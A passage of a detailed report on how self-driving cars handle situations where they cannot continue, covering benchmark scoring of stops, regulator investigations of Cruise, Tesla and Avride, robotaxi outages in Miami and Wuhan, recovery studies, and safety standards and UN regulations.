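| CARLA leaderboard | 50 | 71–100 | 59 |
| Bench2Drive driving score | 50 | 100 | 60 |
| Bench2Drive success | Failure | Success, if in time | Failure |
| DriveHierarchy | 35 | 100 | 20 |
| NAVSIM | 58 | 58 | 0 |
| Gao and colleagues | Failure | Pass | Failure |
| Carton and colleagues | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |

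The CARLA leaderboard and Bench2Drive's driving score rank the crash above the stall, while DriveHierarchy and NAVSIM do the opposite. NAVSIM gives the stall and the 20-second stop the same score because its four-second evaluation ends before the car moves again.

If the car instead stalls at the stop line, 10 metres earlier, it is out of the way of crossing traffic. Carton and colleagues, who tested policies with wrong route commands, would no longer count the stop as unsafe. Its score on the CARLA leaderboard, however, would fall from 50 to 47.5, because the car has covered less of its route. Tuning a model to that score therefore slightly rewards stalling inside the junction rather than before it.

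### Giving credit for a correct stop

A benchmark can give credit for stopping only if its designers know when stopping is right. For *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) built CARLA scenes in which they could determine this by measurement. In one set, two parked cars left a gap that shrank in 12 steps from 3.64 metres to nothing. The car was 1.84 metres wide and needed 2.30 metres with its mirrors and a safety margin, so they labelled the four narrowest gaps as blocked. They tested six learned models and a rule-based expert program three times at each width.

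They also built left turns across oncoming cars and varied the cars' speed or spacing. They counted a gap as usable if it was at least half a second longer than the turning car needed to cross from a standstill. If the gap was too short even for a car already rolling, the right decision was to wait.

Their measure, decision accuracy, averages how often a model gets through cleanly when it can and how often it stops when it can't. A model that always stops scores 0.5, and one that always goes scores at most 0.5. The table compares decision accuracy, which also covers the left turns, with how the models drove at the blocked gaps.

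| Model | Stops at blocked gaps, out of 12 | Driving score at blocked gaps | Decision accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 0 | 52.2 | 0.28 |
| PlanT 2.0 | 3 | 44.0 | 0.56 |
| TF++ | 12 | 40.6 | 0.49 |
| HiP-AD | 11 | 39.2 | 0.44 |
| TFv6 | 12 | 39.1 | 0.60 |
| Rule-based expert | 12 | 37.8 | 0.74 |
| BridgeDrive | 0 | 36.1 | 0.26 |

SimLingo got the best driving score at the blocked gaps by pushing through every one. BridgeDrive also never stopped, but it had the lowest score and once shoved a parked car 55 metres. Individual scores are noisy. When Bulat and colleagues repeated one run with the same settings, they got driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2.

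Models that stopped for parked cars did not reliably wait at junctions. When the gaps in oncoming traffic were too short, TFv6 waited in 6 of 29 cases and BridgeDrive in 3, while the other learned models never waited. Even the expert program waited in only 13.

The labels for the left turns are more debatable than those for the parked cars. The researchers calculated the crossing time, about 2 seconds, from the car's peak acceleration of 7.04 metres per second squared. At that rate, a car reaches 100 km/h in about 4 seconds, which most robotaxi passengers would probably find uncomfortable. A careful driver might wait for a longer gap and lose credit for it. The best two and worst two drivers kept their places when the researchers changed the half-second margin to anything between zero and one second, so the broad ranking doesn't depend on that choice.

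Decision accuracy also does not measure where the car waits. A car counts as going only once it enters the oncoming lane, so waiting at the stop line and waiting in the middle of the junction are scored the same.

### From aggressive to ultra-conservative

Researchers at the University of Michigan have published a test that labels too much caution as well as too little. In Part I, which describes the method, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) define behavioural safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from how a car responds to and interacts with traffic. That risk includes crashes the car causes between other road users or behind itself. The researchers warn that a car may cause a rear-end collision by braking harder or earlier than surrounding drivers expect.

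The method starts with ordinary driving tasks, such as turning left across traffic. For most tasks, the researchers vary the starting distances and speeds, leaving out cases that need almost no response or make a crash unavoidable. The car drives each case three times and fails the whole task if it collides once. Each run without a collision gets a label from a five-step scale. The table gives the limits for two of the measures.

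| Label | Time between the other road user leaving the conflict area and the car entering | Distance at which the car stops behind an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Under 1 second | Contact |
| Assertive | 1–1.5 seconds | Up to 1 metre |
| Normal | 1.5–2 seconds | 1–3 metres |
| Conservative | 2–5 seconds | 3–5 metres |
| Ultra-conservative | 5 seconds or more | Over 5 metres |

Some limits come from studies of human drivers. For instance, the normal stopping distance includes the gap of about 1.4 metres that people leave between cars in a queue. The researchers chose the other limits themselves and call them engineering calibrations.

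*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* applies the method to Autoware, the open-source driving system, in simulation. Autoware passed 6 of 14 tasks. In one of the six, a stopped vehicle partly blocked its lane, and Autoware avoided a collision in all 252 runs. It stopped in 168 runs, and the 165 stops more than 5 metres away counted as ultra-conservative. In the other 84 runs it drove past without stopping, at one point with only 24 centimetres to spare.

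The summary table lists all 84 of those runs as normal, because the only measure for this task is how far from the obstacle the car stops. Passing with 24 centimetres to spare was therefore labelled normal, while stopping 6 metres away was labelled ultra-conservative. These labels don't measure danger. A car that stops 6 metres back has more room to steer around the obstacle, and this test had no vehicle behind that could run into it. The published results also don't show whether Autoware ever got past the obstacle after stopping.

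Autoware had the opposite problem when it was already in a roundabout and another vehicle merged in front of it. It crashed in 102 of 222 runs. In 96 of those crashes, its braking averaged 0.5 metres per second squared or less, which is barely noticeable. Avoiding the typical crash would have required about 4.8. Autoware had priority and mostly kept going until the other vehicle was in its path. It usually began to brake within 1.5 seconds, so slow reactions don't explain most of these crashes.

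In six of the 102, Autoware braked when it should have kept going. It passed the merging point ahead of the other vehicle, slowed from over 4 metres per second to about 0.5, and was hit from behind. Judged by braking strength, some of these runs counted as normal and others as ultra-conservative. The scale rates caution, so it had no suitable label for a crash caused by stopping or nearly stopping in the wrong place.

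In the study, Autoware also drove whole laps among simulated traffic and stopped mid-junction twice. The first time, it had a green light for a left turn but stopped for a car on the crossing road. Its prediction software didn't account for traffic lights, so it predicted that the car would run a red light. The other time, Autoware got stuck in a roundabout after replanning its path around a merging car, a bug that its developers later fixed.

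The main result of the laps was 3 crashes per 1,000 miles, about a thousand times the human rate. This counts only crashes, so neither stop adds to it, and Liu and colleagues leave effects on congestion to future work. Readers who see only the crash rate won't learn about a blocked junction that testers would notice while watching the laps.

### Cruise and Tesla

The US regulator NHTSA has closed two long investigations into cars that braked for no clear reason. Its investigation of the robotaxi company Cruise ended with a recall in August 2024. Its investigation of Tesla's driver-assistance systems ended in June 2026 without a recall, although NHTSA had collected more than three times as many reports about Tesla.

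NHTSA (2024) counted 7,632 hard-braking events by Cruise cars, including some where the car had good reason to brake. The agency found that the cars had contributed to 10 crashes, four of which involved vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists, and caused injuries. That is one crash for about every 760 events, but this ratio doesn't measure the risk of a needless stop, because nobody separated the needless stops from the rest.

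Cruise's recall described three possible causes of hard braking. The software might wrongly predict the path of someone following closely, the sensors might be less precise because that person is so near, or the software might react wrongly to something ahead. The first two are especially bad because they make the car brake hard when someone is close behind it.

NHTSA also reviewed incidents involving immobilised Cruise cars, the part of its investigation closest to the stalls in this report. None had led to a crash or an injury. It concluded that the risk depended heavily on where the car was and also on whether others could see it, noting that the hazard lights came on automatically. These findings are encouraging, but the summary doesn't give the total number of immobilisations or the number inside junctions.

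The Tesla investigation covered about 695,000 cars. NHTSA (2026) lists about 25,900 reports after removing duplicates, and no crashes. Typically, the car slowed by 10 to 20 miles per hour over 1 to 3 seconds on a fast road with nothing ahead. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the slowdown, and the cars did not stop completely or leave their lane.

| | Cruise | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
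| Who was responsible for watching the road | The automated system | The driver |
| Vehicles covered | 1,194 | About 695,000 |
| What the main count includes | 7,632 hard-braking events above set thresholds | About 25,900 reports |
| Crashes | 10 | None identified |
| Outcome | Recall and software updates | No recall |

Crashes are the most obvious reason for the different outcomes. The sizes of the two counts explain very little, because one comes from thresholds in vehicle data and the other mostly from people's reports.

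The way the cars slowed helps explain why one group crashed and the other didn't. If a Tesla drops from 65 to 50 miles per hour in 2 seconds, a car following 2 seconds behind loses about 7 metres of its roughly 58-metre gap during the slowdown, even if its driver does nothing. The gap keeps shrinking until someone reacts, but the Tesla's driver can end the slowdown by pressing the accelerator. In a city, following distances are shorter, and a driverless robotaxi has nobody on board to override a bad decision.

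The two cases also differed in procedure. Cruise filed the recall itself, and NHTSA then closed the case, citing the recall and data showing less hard braking after the updates. Tesla had changed its software in early 2022, and reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. NHTSA closed the Tesla case citing a "low demonstrated hazard", but added that this did not mean there was no defect.

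### Too assertive, or in the way

In May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride, whose cars seemed to have the opposite fault. Avride carries passengers in Dallas through Uber. NHTSA (2026) reported that cars with the company's automated driving system had been in 16 crashes, with one alleged minor injury. Videos showed them changing lanes into other vehicles, failing to slow for vehicles ahead and hitting objects that partly blocked the lane. The agency wrote that this might indicate "inappropriate assertiveness" and a lack of competence.

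A human supervisor was in the driver's seat during all of these crashes, so having someone ready to intervene doesn't always help. A supervisor can probably correct a car that slows down on an open road more easily than one that moves into the next lane without warning. The document opened the investigation, so it records NHTSA's suspicions rather than its conclusions.

The collisions with partly blocking objects involve the same situation as Autoware's stopped-vehicle test. If a company prevented them by making its cars stop 6 metres away, it would satisfy the regulator, but the cars' rating on the Michigan scale would change from aggressive to ultra-conservative.

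Two months later, the agency objected to stops that hadn't caused a crash. In a letter of 8 July 2026 to developers of driverless systems, NHTSA (2026) described "a clear pattern" of cars interfering with emergency services. Some had blocked ambulances and firefighters, and others had driven into active emergency scenes or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. The agency called this a functional insufficiency and said emergency scenes were not rare edge cases. It planned to meet the developers by the end of the month.

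The letter gives no number of incidents and doesn't order a recall. But it applies a broader idea of harm than the Cruise summary, in which NHTSA noted that no immobilised car had caused a crash or injury. By the letter's standard, a car that stands in front of an ambulance endangers the public even without a collision.

### When a stop counts as unsafe

Many people treat a stop as the safe default. A stationary car can't run anyone over, and mistakes at higher speeds are likely to have worse results. Stopping also gives the software, or someone at the company, time to work out what is ahead. The Cruise immobilisations that NHTSA reviewed support this view, since none led to a crash.

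Whether a stop is safe depends partly on where the car stops. In the crossing example in the previous section, a robotaxi that stopped after 2 seconds turned a safe crossing into a crash at 29 km/h. Braking to a stop also carries risks, as Cruise's hard braking showed. Stopping is a good default for a car that hasn't entered the junction, but once the car is inside, the default needs to depend on how quickly it can get clear.

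Others argue that a stop is unsafe wherever people don't expect it. The best evidence for this is drivers' reaction times. Liu and colleagues use about 0.7 seconds for a driver who expects to brake and 1.5 seconds for one who is surprised. In the same crossing example, the other driver had 1.1 seconds left to start braking, and so would have hit the robotaxi unless they expected it to stop.

This goes too far as a definition, though. A car should stop for a child who runs out from behind a van, even though nobody expects it to. The Tesla reports also describe thousands of unexpected slowdowns but no identified crashes. Surprise makes a stop more dangerous, so it should count against stopping, but a serious enough hazard ahead can outweigh it. Expectations also change. People who get used to hesitant robotaxis may leave more room, and it would be odd if that made the same needless stop acceptable.

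A third view is that a stop is unsafe if a competent, careful human driver wouldn't have made it. This standard gives the right answer in the child and Tesla cases, and it applies equally to cars that are too assertive. Regulators argue similarly. In its letter, NHTSA points out that human drivers who get in the way of emergency crews face fines and even jail. Carton and colleagues also used a human standard.

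But the standard is hard to turn into a test. People in recordings don't always drive carefully, and even the Michigan researchers had to choose many of their limits themselves. A human driver can also wave someone through or talk to a police officer. Some situations, such as a car losing several sensors halfway through a turn, have no good human equivalent. It is more useful to ask what a careful driver would do with the same information and abilities, but testers would then have to know what the car had detected, and Liu and colleagues deliberately treat the car as a black box.

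Despite these problems, the human standard is the best of the three because it requires the tester to consider why the car stopped as well as where. The 20-second stop in the invented drive would be right if a pedestrian was crossing the exit, but wrong if a plastic bag was blowing across it. Of the seven rules in that table, only NAVSIM's takes the reason into account, by comparing the car's progress with how far it could safely have gone, though only over four seconds at a time.

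## How a vehicle falls back when it cannot go on

When a self-driving car can't continue as planned, its software has to detect the problem, choose a fallback and carry it out. Afterwards the car either resumes driving by itself or waits for help. A mistake at any step can make the fallback more dangerous than the problem that triggered it.

### Detecting that something is wrong

Hardware faults are the easiest to detect, because engineers know what output to expect from a working part. An unfamiliar junction is harder to detect, since every sensor may be working properly.

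One method is to train several driving models on the same recordings, each from a different random start, and compare their plans. The plans should match at an ordinary crossroads. They are more likely to differ where the recordings contain few similar situations, so the software can treat a wide spread as a warning. Fatima, Ellefsen and Moonen (2026), in *CRRL*, mention a method of this kind called RIP, which can choose a path by its average rating across the models or by its worst rating. Suppose three models rate one path 9, 9 and 1 out of 10, and another path 6, 6 and 6. The first path has the higher average, but the worst-case rule picks the second because its lowest rating is 6 rather than 1. Fatima and colleagues note that RIP takes a lot of computing and doesn't cover every kind of unfamiliar situation. It can also miss a problem if all the models make the same mistake, such as choosing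 a route that every training drive took but that roadworks have since closed.

A map check compares what the sensors detect with the stored map. A kerb in the middle of a mapped lane suggests that the road has changed. The check can't detect an officer's hand signal, which no map contains, and it can mislead the car if the map is wrong.

A domain monitor compares the car's position, speed and surroundings with the limits of its operational design domain, the conditions the car is meant to drive in. The edge of a service area is easy to check because the company drew it. Heavy rain and work zones are harder to check because software has to recognise them first. Measured detection rates for map checks and domain monitors are hard to find.

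A warning also helps only if the car responds to it well. *AutoAgent0* (2026) reports a test of an uncertainty monitor on 80 ordinary CARLA routes and 80 matching routes with unfamiliar situations. The monitor slowed the car when the driving model, SparseDriveV2, rated none of its possible paths clearly above the rest. With the monitor, the share of routes completed successfully fell from 63.8% to 46.3%, while the driving score barely changed. On the unfamiliar routes, where the monitor should have been most useful, success fell from 52.5% to 32.5%. The car drove each route only once, but the drop is large.

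### Choosing where to stop

Waiting before the junction is usually the best choice, because a car at the stop line is out of the way of crossing traffic. To stop there safely, the software has to detect the problem early. A car approaching at 50 km/h needs about 24 metres to stop if it brakes at 4 m/s². If the software detects the problem only 15 metres before the line, the car has to brake at more than 6 m/s², which is risky if someone is close behind. Waiting doesn't help if the situation won't change. A car whose exit is closed for roadworks will stay at the line until it gets a new route.

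Continuing slowly gives the sensors more time and shortens the stopping distance. It requires that the car has a reliable view of the next few metres and that other traffic can cope with its low speed. Inside a junction, slowing down can raise the risk of a collision because the car takes longer to clear the conflict area. In the earlier crossing example, the robotaxi cleared this area in 3 seconds at 5 metres per second, and the other car arrived after 4.3 seconds. At 2 metres per second, the robotaxi would need 7.5 seconds and would still be there when the other car arrived.

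Once the car is inside the junction, it is often safer to drive through and stop beyond it than to stop inside. To do this, the car needs working steering, enough sensing to avoid people on the way, and free road past the exit. If it loses its sensors as it enters and takes 3 seconds to clear the junction, it must rely on an old picture of the scene for that time, in which a cyclist can travel 15 metres. The car cannot clear the junction if there is a queue at the exit, which is a good reason not to enter until there is room on the far side.

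Pulling over gets the car out of traffic, but it is the most demanding fallback. The car needs a free kerb or shoulder, software that can recognise it, and often time to change lanes. Bridges and ramps may have no suitable place to stop.

Stopping in the lane is the least demanding fallback, since the car needs little more than brakes and steering, so it is the last resort when most other systems have failed. It works badly on fast roads because drivers coming up behind need a long distance to stop. At 70 km/h, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 61 metres.

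Robotaxi companies publish little about how their cars choose between these options. One exception is Cruise's *Informational Filing Concerning Public Release of Quinn Emanuel Investigation Report* (2024), which lists five "degraded states" for malfunctions.

| State | What has gone wrong | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A minor fault that needs servicing | Keeps working until the end of the shift |
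| 2 | A tolerable fault in a safety system | Finishes its trip, under tighter limits if necessary, and returns to base |
| 3 | A fault that puts its ability to drive at risk | Pulls over at the side of the road |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Uses a backup system to slow gradually and steer out of places such as junctions before stopping |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

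This is a form of graceful degradation. Only the description of the fourth state mentions junctions. In the fifth state, a car that lost its main driving system halfway through a left turn would apparently stop in the conflict area.

### A pullover that dragged a pedestrian

Cruise had a separate set of responses for collisions, and on 2 October 2023 one of them seriously worsened a crash in San Francisco. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, reconstructed what happened from the car's data and video.

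A human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car began to brake a quarter of a second before it hit her at about 30 km/h. To avoid hitting her, it would have had to request braking about half a second sooner, when she landed in its lane. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have avoided the collision either.

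The car stopped 1.8 seconds after the impact but almost immediately drove on to pull over, which was avoidable. It dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 12 km/h.

The software misjudged where the car had hit the pedestrian. It relied on tracking data from just before the collision, when the relevant lidar sensors detected only her raised leg, and this data placed her at the car's side. The software therefore recorded a side impact, for which the response was to stop in the outermost lane. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, and the car would have stayed where it was.

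The car was already in the outermost lane. But Cruise's map had the lane's edge labelled wrongly, so the software didn't accept the position as a place to stop.

A camera on the left side showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but never classified or tracked them. The car stopped only because one rear wheel was turning differently from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. The car entered a degraded state 5.8 seconds after the impact and came to rest 3 seconds later. According to Exponent, an alert human driver would have known there had been an impact and wouldn't have driven on without checking.

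Exponent relied on data from Cruise, and its published analysis is heavily redacted, but the sequence of events is still well documented. Clearing the lane makes sense after another car has scraped the side. But if there is any chance that someone is under the car, it should stay put despite the delay, because moving can kill them. The software should have required good evidence that nobody was there before it moved, but it moved because it had located the impact at the side.

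### The edge of a service area

In early 2026, a Waymo car stopped diagonally across an on-ramp to the MacArthur Causeway in Miami. Miami New Times reports that, according to the rider, the car had reached the edge of its service area and trapped them for 45 minutes. Neither the highway patrol nor a Waymo technician would move it, and a tow truck eventually took it away.

If the rider's explanation is right, the car reached the edge of its service area with no good option left, apparently because it had already passed the last place where it could turn off or park. Detecting the boundary wasn't the problem, since a service area has fixed edges that the software knows before the trip begins. A monitor that only checks whether the car is inside its domain will always be late on a ramp. It also has to check whether the car can still reach a safe stopping place before the domain ends. If that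 place is 300 metres before the boundary, the fallback has to begin there.

### More than 100 stopped cars in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 Apollo Go robotaxis, run by the internet company Baidu, stopped on roads in Wuhan, China. According to TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026), some stood in fast lanes or in the middle of elevated roads with their hazard lights flashing. Police blamed a system malfunction and reported no injuries.

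The doors still opened, but the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* describes passengers who were afraid to get out because their car had stopped in the middle lane of a ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. Some passengers spent nearly two hours inside, according to local media cited in The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*.

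Passengers also had difficulty getting help. One passenger's screen showed that staff would arrive in about 5 minutes, but nobody had come after 10. When the passenger pressed the SOS button, customer service said there was a network fault, according to 金融科技日报's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Another passenger, quoted in 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), said the system repeatedly cut off SOS calls and that customer service answered only after more than 20 calls.

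Apollo Go resumed service in some outer districts in August, but as of early September Baidu still hadn't disclosed the cause of the Wuhan outage, 金融科技日报 reports. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, cites a Tongji University professor who thought a broken link between the cars and the company's servers was more likely than a fault in the driving software. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary from 凤凰网科技, presents the lost link as the established cause. It says the lost link triggered a fallback that stopped each car where it was, and that several vehicles ran into the stopped cars from behind. Neither account is an official finding.

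If the link did fail, each car may have behaved as designed. One robotaxi that loses its connection and stops for a few minutes is mostly a nuisance, but a server failure can stop every car at once and cut off the remote staff who would normally help. TechNode cites analysts who criticised the design for overlooking a failure of the whole fleet.

It would also have been an unnecessarily drastic fallback. A car with working sensors and driving software doesn't need a connection to leave the ring road at the next exit and park. Exiting and parking would be a response for the second or third state on Cruise's scale, but the Wuhan cars behaved as if they were in the fifth.

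### What remote staff can do

Waymo has about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The agents advise the cars but don't drive them. About half work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. A specially trained team in the United States responds to collisions, deals with police and arranges towing.

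A delay matters less when remote staff give advice than when they steer. At 50 km/h, a car travels 7 metres in half a second, so someone steering over a slow connection would be reacting to an old picture. Advice such as which way to go round an obstacle stays useful for longer, and the car's own software can still brake for a pedestrian. Markey (2026) found that companies have different standards for the delay and for staff qualifications.

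Advice can't repair a broken car or reach one that has lost its connection. It may also come too late for a car in the conflict area, where danger can develop within a couple of seconds.

Requests from many cars at once can overwhelm even a generously staffed team, as in the San Francisco power cut. At a hypothetical rate of one request per car every two hours, with each answer taking one minute, 3,000 cars would keep an average of only 25 of the 70 agents busy. But if 1,000 cars sent a request in the same minute, the last one would wait more than 14 minutes.

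SFCTA reports that the power cut also delayed Waymo's answers on its hotline for first responders, so crews with a robotaxi in their way had trouble reaching the company. Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to its depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive. City officials and Waymo agree that first responders do too much of the work of removing disabled cars.

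### Recovering without help

A car that could free itself would need help from agents and tow trucks less often. Two studies from 2026 tested self-recovery in simulators. In both, stuck cars got moving again more often, but recovery could cause collisions.

Fatima and colleagues added a recovery module to a driving policy trained by reinforcement learning in CARLA. The module takes over if the car hits something, leaves the road or stays below 0.5 km/h for more than 50 simulation steps. It then tries short forward and reverse moves. An attempt counts as successful if the car exceeds 5 km/h within 30 steps, even if it gets stuck again soon afterward.

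The researchers also trained a version of the policy to work with the module. A statistical model, fitted to driving logs, estimated how likely each move was to end in a failure such as a collision. During recovery, the policy earned a bonus of up to 0.5 per step, with larger bonuses for safer moves. The researchers call this causal training because the model represents assumed causes and effects, such as speed affecting the risk of a collision. In the last row of the table, the model also chose the recovery moves. Each figure is an average over 20 runs.

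| Policy and recovery method | Time stalled: T-junction, roundabout | Distance driven: T-junction, roundabout | Successful recovery attempts: T-junction, roundabout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy, no recovery | 67%, 36% | 16 m, 30 m | None made |
| Original policy, moves in a fixed order | 59%, 24% | 9 m, 33 m | 31%, 2% |
| Retrained policy, moves in a fixed order | 33%, 25% | 24 m, 48 m | 17%, 6% |
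| Retrained policy, lowest-risk move | 34%, 30% | 23 m, 44 m | 26%, 6% |

Adding the module to the original policy made the car cover less distance at the T-junction. After the module backed the car out, the policy repeated the actions that had got it stuck. Retraining halved the time the car spent stalled there, but most recovery attempts still failed.

The retrained policy with recovery moves in a fixed order also collided far more often than the original policy without recovery. Collisions rose from 1.0 to about 2.6 per run at the T-junction and from 0.75 to 5.3 at the roundabout. Fatima and colleagues say that their collision counts are too high for safe deployment and attribute the increase mainly to the recovery moves.

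The experiment gives only weak support for the causal part. Choosing moves with the causal model made almost no measurable difference compared with trying them in a fixed order. The retrained policy had also practised with the module for up to 2,000 runs, and the experiment didn't include a version with the same practice but no causal bonus. The researchers acknowledge that the improvement may come from getting used to the module.

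*AutoAgent0* describes a system that leaves the driving model unchanged and checks each planned path against a separate assessment of the scene. If no path passes, a vision-language model chooses a manoeuvre, such as creeping forward, going round an obstacle or reversing. The system then checks the new path against a set of rules. If the path fails, the vision-language model receives the reason and can revise its choice before the car moves.

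The table shows what each part added to SparseDriveV2 on Fail2Drive, a CARLA benchmark that pairs ordinary routes with unfamiliar versions of them.

| System | Routes completed successfully | Collisions per 100 routes |
|---|---|---|
| SparseDriveV2 alone | 63.4% | 44.5 |
| With path checks and a cautious fallback | 60.0% | 9.5 |
| With better scene information as well | 74.0% | 5.0 |
| With recovery manoeuvres as well | 83.4% | 14.5 |

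Compared with the cautious fallback in the third row, the recovery manoeuvres led to about 9 more successful routes per 100, and about 9 more collisions. The full system was still much safer than SparseDriveV2 alone. Whether adding the manoeuvres is an improvement depends on how bad the extra collisions were, which the count doesn't show.

Choosing the right manoeuvre mattered more than having several to choose from. When the system picked one at random, it completed 73.0% of routes and had 21 collisions per 100, both worse than with the cautious fallback. When the vision-language model had up to three tries but was not given the reasons for rejection, success was 77.3%, no higher than with a single try. With the reasons, success reached 83.4%, although about a third of the recovery attempts still failed.

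The system avoided some collisions by stopping, because no manoeuvre in its library fitted the space. This happened most often where the car had to squeeze past something. Perception also limited the system, and success rose to 90.3% when the researchers gave it perfect information about the scene.

Each recovery decision also takes seconds, because the vision-language model has to process the scene. That delay is acceptable for a car stuck behind a parked lorry. But a robotaxi in the conflict area needs a faster way to decide whether to keep going, because a crossing car at 50 km/h covers about 28 metres in 2 seconds.

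## What standards and law require when a vehicle cannot go on

Two kinds of rules apply to a car that cannot go on. Engineering standards define terms and methods, and companies mostly follow them by choice, while regulations and statutes bind whoever builds or runs the car. Both were often written for a broken car, or for a person who fails to take over the driving, so it is worth checking how they apply to a car that is working properly.

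Suppose a robotaxi reaches a wide crossing with no lane markings. Every part of the car works and the crossing is within its operational design domain, but its driving policy was trained on few junctions of this shape. The car drives in, finds no path that scores well, and stops in the conflict area. It stays there for four minutes with its hazard lights on and is not hit.

### A definition that a stalled car can meet

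SAE International, an engineers' association, publishes J3016, which supplies most of the field's vocabulary. The 2021 edition defines the levels of driving automation. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over when the system requests it. At Level 4, the system handles its own fallback within set conditions, as a robotaxi must. J3016 only defines terms, so a car can meet its definition of Level 4 and still be dangerous.

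Under J3016, a Level 4 system performs a fallback after a failure that affects its driving, or when it leaves its operational design domain. Neither has happened to the robotaxi at the unmarked crossing, so its stop may not be a fallback under the standard. If the company had excluded unmarked crossings from the domain, the same stop would probably count as one.

The fallback should end in a minimal risk condition. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* records how the British standards body changed its definition of this term in 2020. In January, BSI defined it as a state in which the likelihood of a collision "is minimised". By June, the definition was a "stable, stopped condition" that a driver or system brings about to reduce the risk of a crash. J3016 has nearly the same wording as the June definition.

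"Reduce" is a much weaker word, because it doesn't specify what the risk is compared with. A car stopped in the conflict area is less likely to run someone over than one that drives on without a plan, so it can meet the newer definition even if stopping 15 metres further on would have been far safer.

A related standard, ISO 23793-1, classifies the manoeuvres that lead to a minimal risk condition, including stops in a traffic lane and on the shoulder. It gives test procedures only for the two simplest types, a straight stop and a stop within the lane, and doesn't cover how the car detects that it needs to stop (ISO, 2024). A company could therefore show that its car stops properly in a lane without showing that the car would recognise a junction it can't handle.

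### Faults, and failures without a fault

The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when a car's electrical or electronic systems malfunction. Engineers rate each hazard on the severity of the harm (up to 3), how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter (up to 4), and how hard it would be for the people involved to avoid the harm (up to 3). A total of 7 puts the hazard at integrity level A, 8 at B, 9 at C and 10 at D. Higher levels require stricter development and testing. A fault that could make the car brake hard in a busy junction might get ratings of 2, 4 and 3, which would put it at level C.

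The robotaxi at the unmarked crossing has not malfunctioned, so ISO 26262 does not cover its stall. ISO 21448, published in 2022, is meant to fill this gap. It covers hazards from "functional insufficiencies", where a system works as built but isn't good enough for the situation. In the standard's terms, the unmarked crossing is a triggering condition, and the insufficiency is the driving policy's poor handling of its layout. NHTSA used the same term in its July 2026 letter about emergency scenes.

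Under ISO 21448, engineers deal with known hazardous scenarios by improving the system or restricting where it drives, and they test to find scenarios nobody has thought of. The company chooses and justifies its own limit for the remaining risk. For rare layouts, checking even a modest limit takes a lot of driving. To show with 95% confidence that its cars stall in fewer than one in 10,000 crossings of unmarked junctions, a company needs about 30,000 such crossings without a stall. If one junction in 1,000 is unmarked, its cars would have to cross about 30 million junctions in ordinary driving, so the company would probably rely on simulation for much of the evidence.

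UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) requires a safety case. For the stalled robotaxi, the company might claim that its cars do not stop in a conflict area unless traffic requires it. It would argue that the cars check for a usable path before entering, and offer closed-loop tests of unfamiliar junctions as evidence. The stall would count against the claim, and the company would have to correct the car or the argument. UL 4600 lists many things a safety case must consider, but it does not set a minimum level of driving performance.

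ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, gives guidance on designing and testing Level 3 and Level 4 systems as a whole. It brings together work on faults, insufficiencies and cybersecurity. It treats fallback as a function that engineers must design and test like any other.

| Standard | What it covers | The stalled robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| SAE J3016 | Terms and levels | May meet the definition of a minimal risk condition without having performed a fallback |
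| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions | Outside its scope |
| ISO 21448 | Insufficiencies without a fault | A hazard to find and reduce, to a limit the company sets |
| UL 4600 | Safety case | Evidence against a claim in the company's argument |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Design and testing of the whole system | A weakness that design and testing should bring out |

None of these documents limits how long a car may stop in a junction, and they are largely voluntary in the United States. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer who led the drafting of UL 4600, urged Congress to take them more seriously, and in *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023) he called conformance to the industry's own standards "the only viable way to get safety". He may be overstating this, but a company that follows ISO 21448 at least has to look for the unmarked crossing before its passengers encounter it.

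### Two UN documents and two timetables

On 24 June 2026, the UN vehicle standards forum WP.29 adopted two documents that *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The documents have largely the same technical requirements but different legal effects.

Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 treaty whose members include the United States and China. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each member is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of such a regulation once a vote has established it. A member that decides it can't do so tells WP.29 why in writing. The June vote therefore established the text, but carmakers have to follow it only in countries that have written it into national law.

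UN Regulation No. 185 comes under a 1958 treaty on type approval, in which an authority approves a vehicle model before it goes on sale and other members recognise the approval. The EU, Japan and the United Kingdom belong to this treaty, but the United States and China do not. The United Nations (2026) notified members of the draft on 30 July. The regulation becomes binding after six months unless more than a fifth of members object, so it could become binding at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. In early December 2026, members could still object.

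This explains most of the disagreement about when the rules take effect. In CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, the secretary of the UN working party that prepared the rules expects them to take effect in January 2027, which fits the timetable for Regulation 185. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) gives a date about a month after adoption, which is close to the date of the UN notice that started the six-month period.

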